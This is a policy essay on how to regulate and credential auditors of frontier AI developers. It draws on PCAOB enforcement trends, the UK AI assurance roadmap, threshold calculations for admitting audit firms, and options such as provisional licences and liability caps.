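The PCAOB has been under political pressure. The House voted in 2025 to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

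As of late 2026 the PCAOB was still inspecting firms and publishing results, although its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had announced plans to overhaul the inspection program (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In October PCAOB staff reported that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

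Outsiders can't tell whether the audits or the inspections changed. A law setting up an inspector for AI audits could easily avoid this problem without revealing trade secrets. It could require the inspector to publish how many draft findings it dropped, at whose request, and for what general reason.

An inspector of AI auditors would have far fewer audits to examine. If five large developers each had one audit a year, it could inspect all five. But deficiency rates would mean almost nothing, because an audit firm with two clients could only have a rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent. The inspector would do better to describe each fault it finds than to publish rates.

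### Removing an auditor

The PCAOB withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. In September 2026 it released criticisms of this kind from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). It can also fine firms, bar individual accountants and revoke a firm's registration.

Revoking a Big Four firm's registration would be drastic, because the four firms audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the American stock market's value. Each of the firm's clients would need a new auditor, and the other three firms may have consulting contracts that disqualify them. The problem is worse in AI: if only two teams can test for biological risks, removing one leaves every developer with the same auditor. Both teams would know this, so the threat of removal might not worry them much. A regulator could more credibly threaten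 to bar the lead auditor responsible for a bad audit, or to stop the firm from taking new clients until it has corrected its methods.

### Britain's plan for an AI audit profession

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. In September 2025 it chose to begin with people.

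The government thought certified processes would make audits more consistent, but it feared that they would suggest a consensus on methods that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to change those methods. In a similar scheme for cybersecurity, approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost put off many companies. Accreditation could give assurance firms credibility abroad, but the government thought it would be hard to write requirements for all of them because their work varies so much. Few technical standards existed for accredited firms to apply.

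Certifying people has some of the same problems, since someone still has to decide what a competent auditor knows. It does let auditors change methods without waiting for a new certificate. However, AI audits take a team, and a register of individuals doesn't show whether a particular team has the right mix of skills.

The government also thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body. It planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a list of the information auditors need from their clients. Certification would come later, probably starting with auditing because it is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

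Progress has been slow. In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced the group that will do this work. BCS, a professional body for IT, leads the group, which has an initial term of one year. By late September all three documents were under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), but the field still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body. The first round of an £11 million innovation fund, due to open in the spring, was only about to take applications. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a center to improve how people measure AI systems, which may help auditors more than a code of ethics.

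In November Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" and asked the government to support flexible routes to certification. Buckley works for techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so this assessment comes from inside the consortium. Other members also have a stake in the outcome. BSI already sells AI audits, and BCS wants AI assurance professionals to be registered and could end up issuing the credentials.

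The roadmap covers the whole market, which employs an estimated 12,500 people in Britain. Most of them work on systems much less powerful than frontier models. Even if the roadmap succeeds, a certificate designed for auditing a bank's chatbot won't qualify someone to investigate whether a model can help design a pathogen.

### How high to set the bar

Many auditors already find it hard to recruit the right people, and a demanding entry test would exclude some existing firms. A lenient test would encourage the race to the bottom that Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn about in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*. Organizations that train and certify auditors compete for candidates, and the easiest way to attract them is to offer a faster, cheaper course. Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. The roadmap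 found that no existing AI assurance certification came from a UKAS-accredited organization.

A rough calculation shows what a regulator gives up at either extreme. Suppose 12 firms apply to audit frontier developers. Four of them would find 90 percent of serious faults and the other eight would find 70 percent. The regulator asks each firm to audit a fictional developer with ten planted faults, and admits those that find enough of them. On average, the results would be:

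| Faults a firm must find | Stronger firms admitted | Weaker firms admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 8 of 10 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 7 of 10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 9.1 |

If there are five developers and each firm can audit only one at a time, the strictest test leaves one developer without an auditor and excludes one of the four stronger firms. The most lenient test admits enough firms, but more than half of those admitted are weak.

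The strictness of the test for admitting auditors matters more when developers choose their own. If a board assigns auditors at random, they would find an average of about 84 percent of faults under the strictest test and 79 percent under the most lenient, a modest loss in return for having enough auditors. But if developers choose their auditors and prefer the ones that find less, all five could hire a weak firm under the lenient test. A country that lets developers choose therefore needs a stricter test, and will have fewer auditors as a result.

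Some entry requirements favor large firms without testing skill. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' revenue. Ernst & Young could arrange that for a client with $20 billion in revenue, but a 30-person research group might not be able to. While Canada was still considering an AI bill, *Auditors have a role in Canadian AI governance initiatives* observed that big accounting and inspection firms were already well placed to do AI audits, although the rules hadn't settled what would qualify them. The PCAOB's figures give some support for preferring large firms, since the Big Four had the lowest deficiency rates. But their clients differ from those of smaller firms, and skill at auditing accounts doesn't carry over to testing for dangerous capabilities.

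### Ways to let auditors in without lowering the bar for good

Lawmakers could phase in the requirements, as ISO/IEC 42006 does for lead auditors. The standard normally requires them to have experience from three audits of AI management systems. Hardly anyone had that experience when it came out, so for up to two years after 2025 it accepts three information-security audits instead. This works when a neighboring profession has most of the skills. An information-security auditor can learn to check an AI company's sign-offs fairly quickly, but won't learn elicitation just by having a two-year grace period. A law could instead phase in requirements by task, starting with audits of records and controls and adding judgments about safety when more people can make them. The law should also fix the end date, because firms that entered under the easier rules will have a reason to lobby to keep them.

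Under a provisional license, a new firm would carry out a few audits and another team would repeat part of its work, as in the Gujarat re-checks. If each re-check cost $100,000, supervising the firm's first three audits would cost $300,000, which is little compared with the price of the audits. The re-checks would also reveal more about the firm than an entry exam. However, the people doing them would come from the same small pool as the firm's auditors, and established firms may be reluctant to approve a competitor. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute would be a better choice to do the re-checks.

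Publishing audit reports costs even less and bars no one from auditing. Researchers found the impossible ratios in New York's hiring audits because employers had posted them online. Competitors and academics could check AI developers' audits in the same way, and an audit firm that expects experts to read its work has a reason to be careful. However, readers can't check what the developer has redacted, and they usually find mistakes only after the model is in use. Publication therefore works better alongside an entry test than in place of one.

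Making auditors liable for careless work would give them a reason to turn down audits they can't do well, even if the regulator had misjudged their skill. But liability is slow and unpredictable. A German woman who sued TÜV Rheinland over her PIP breast implants lost in the German courts, while a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. Liability also works poorly against a small firm that can't pay damages, and requiring enough insurance to cover a catastrophe would leave only the largest firms in the market.

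Capping an auditor's liability at a multiple of the audit fee would be more sensible than the near-immunity in the FRONTIER Act. If a firm that charged $1 million could owe up to $5 million for careless work, a small evaluator could probably buy insurance, and the insurer would have its own reasons to ask who was on the team.
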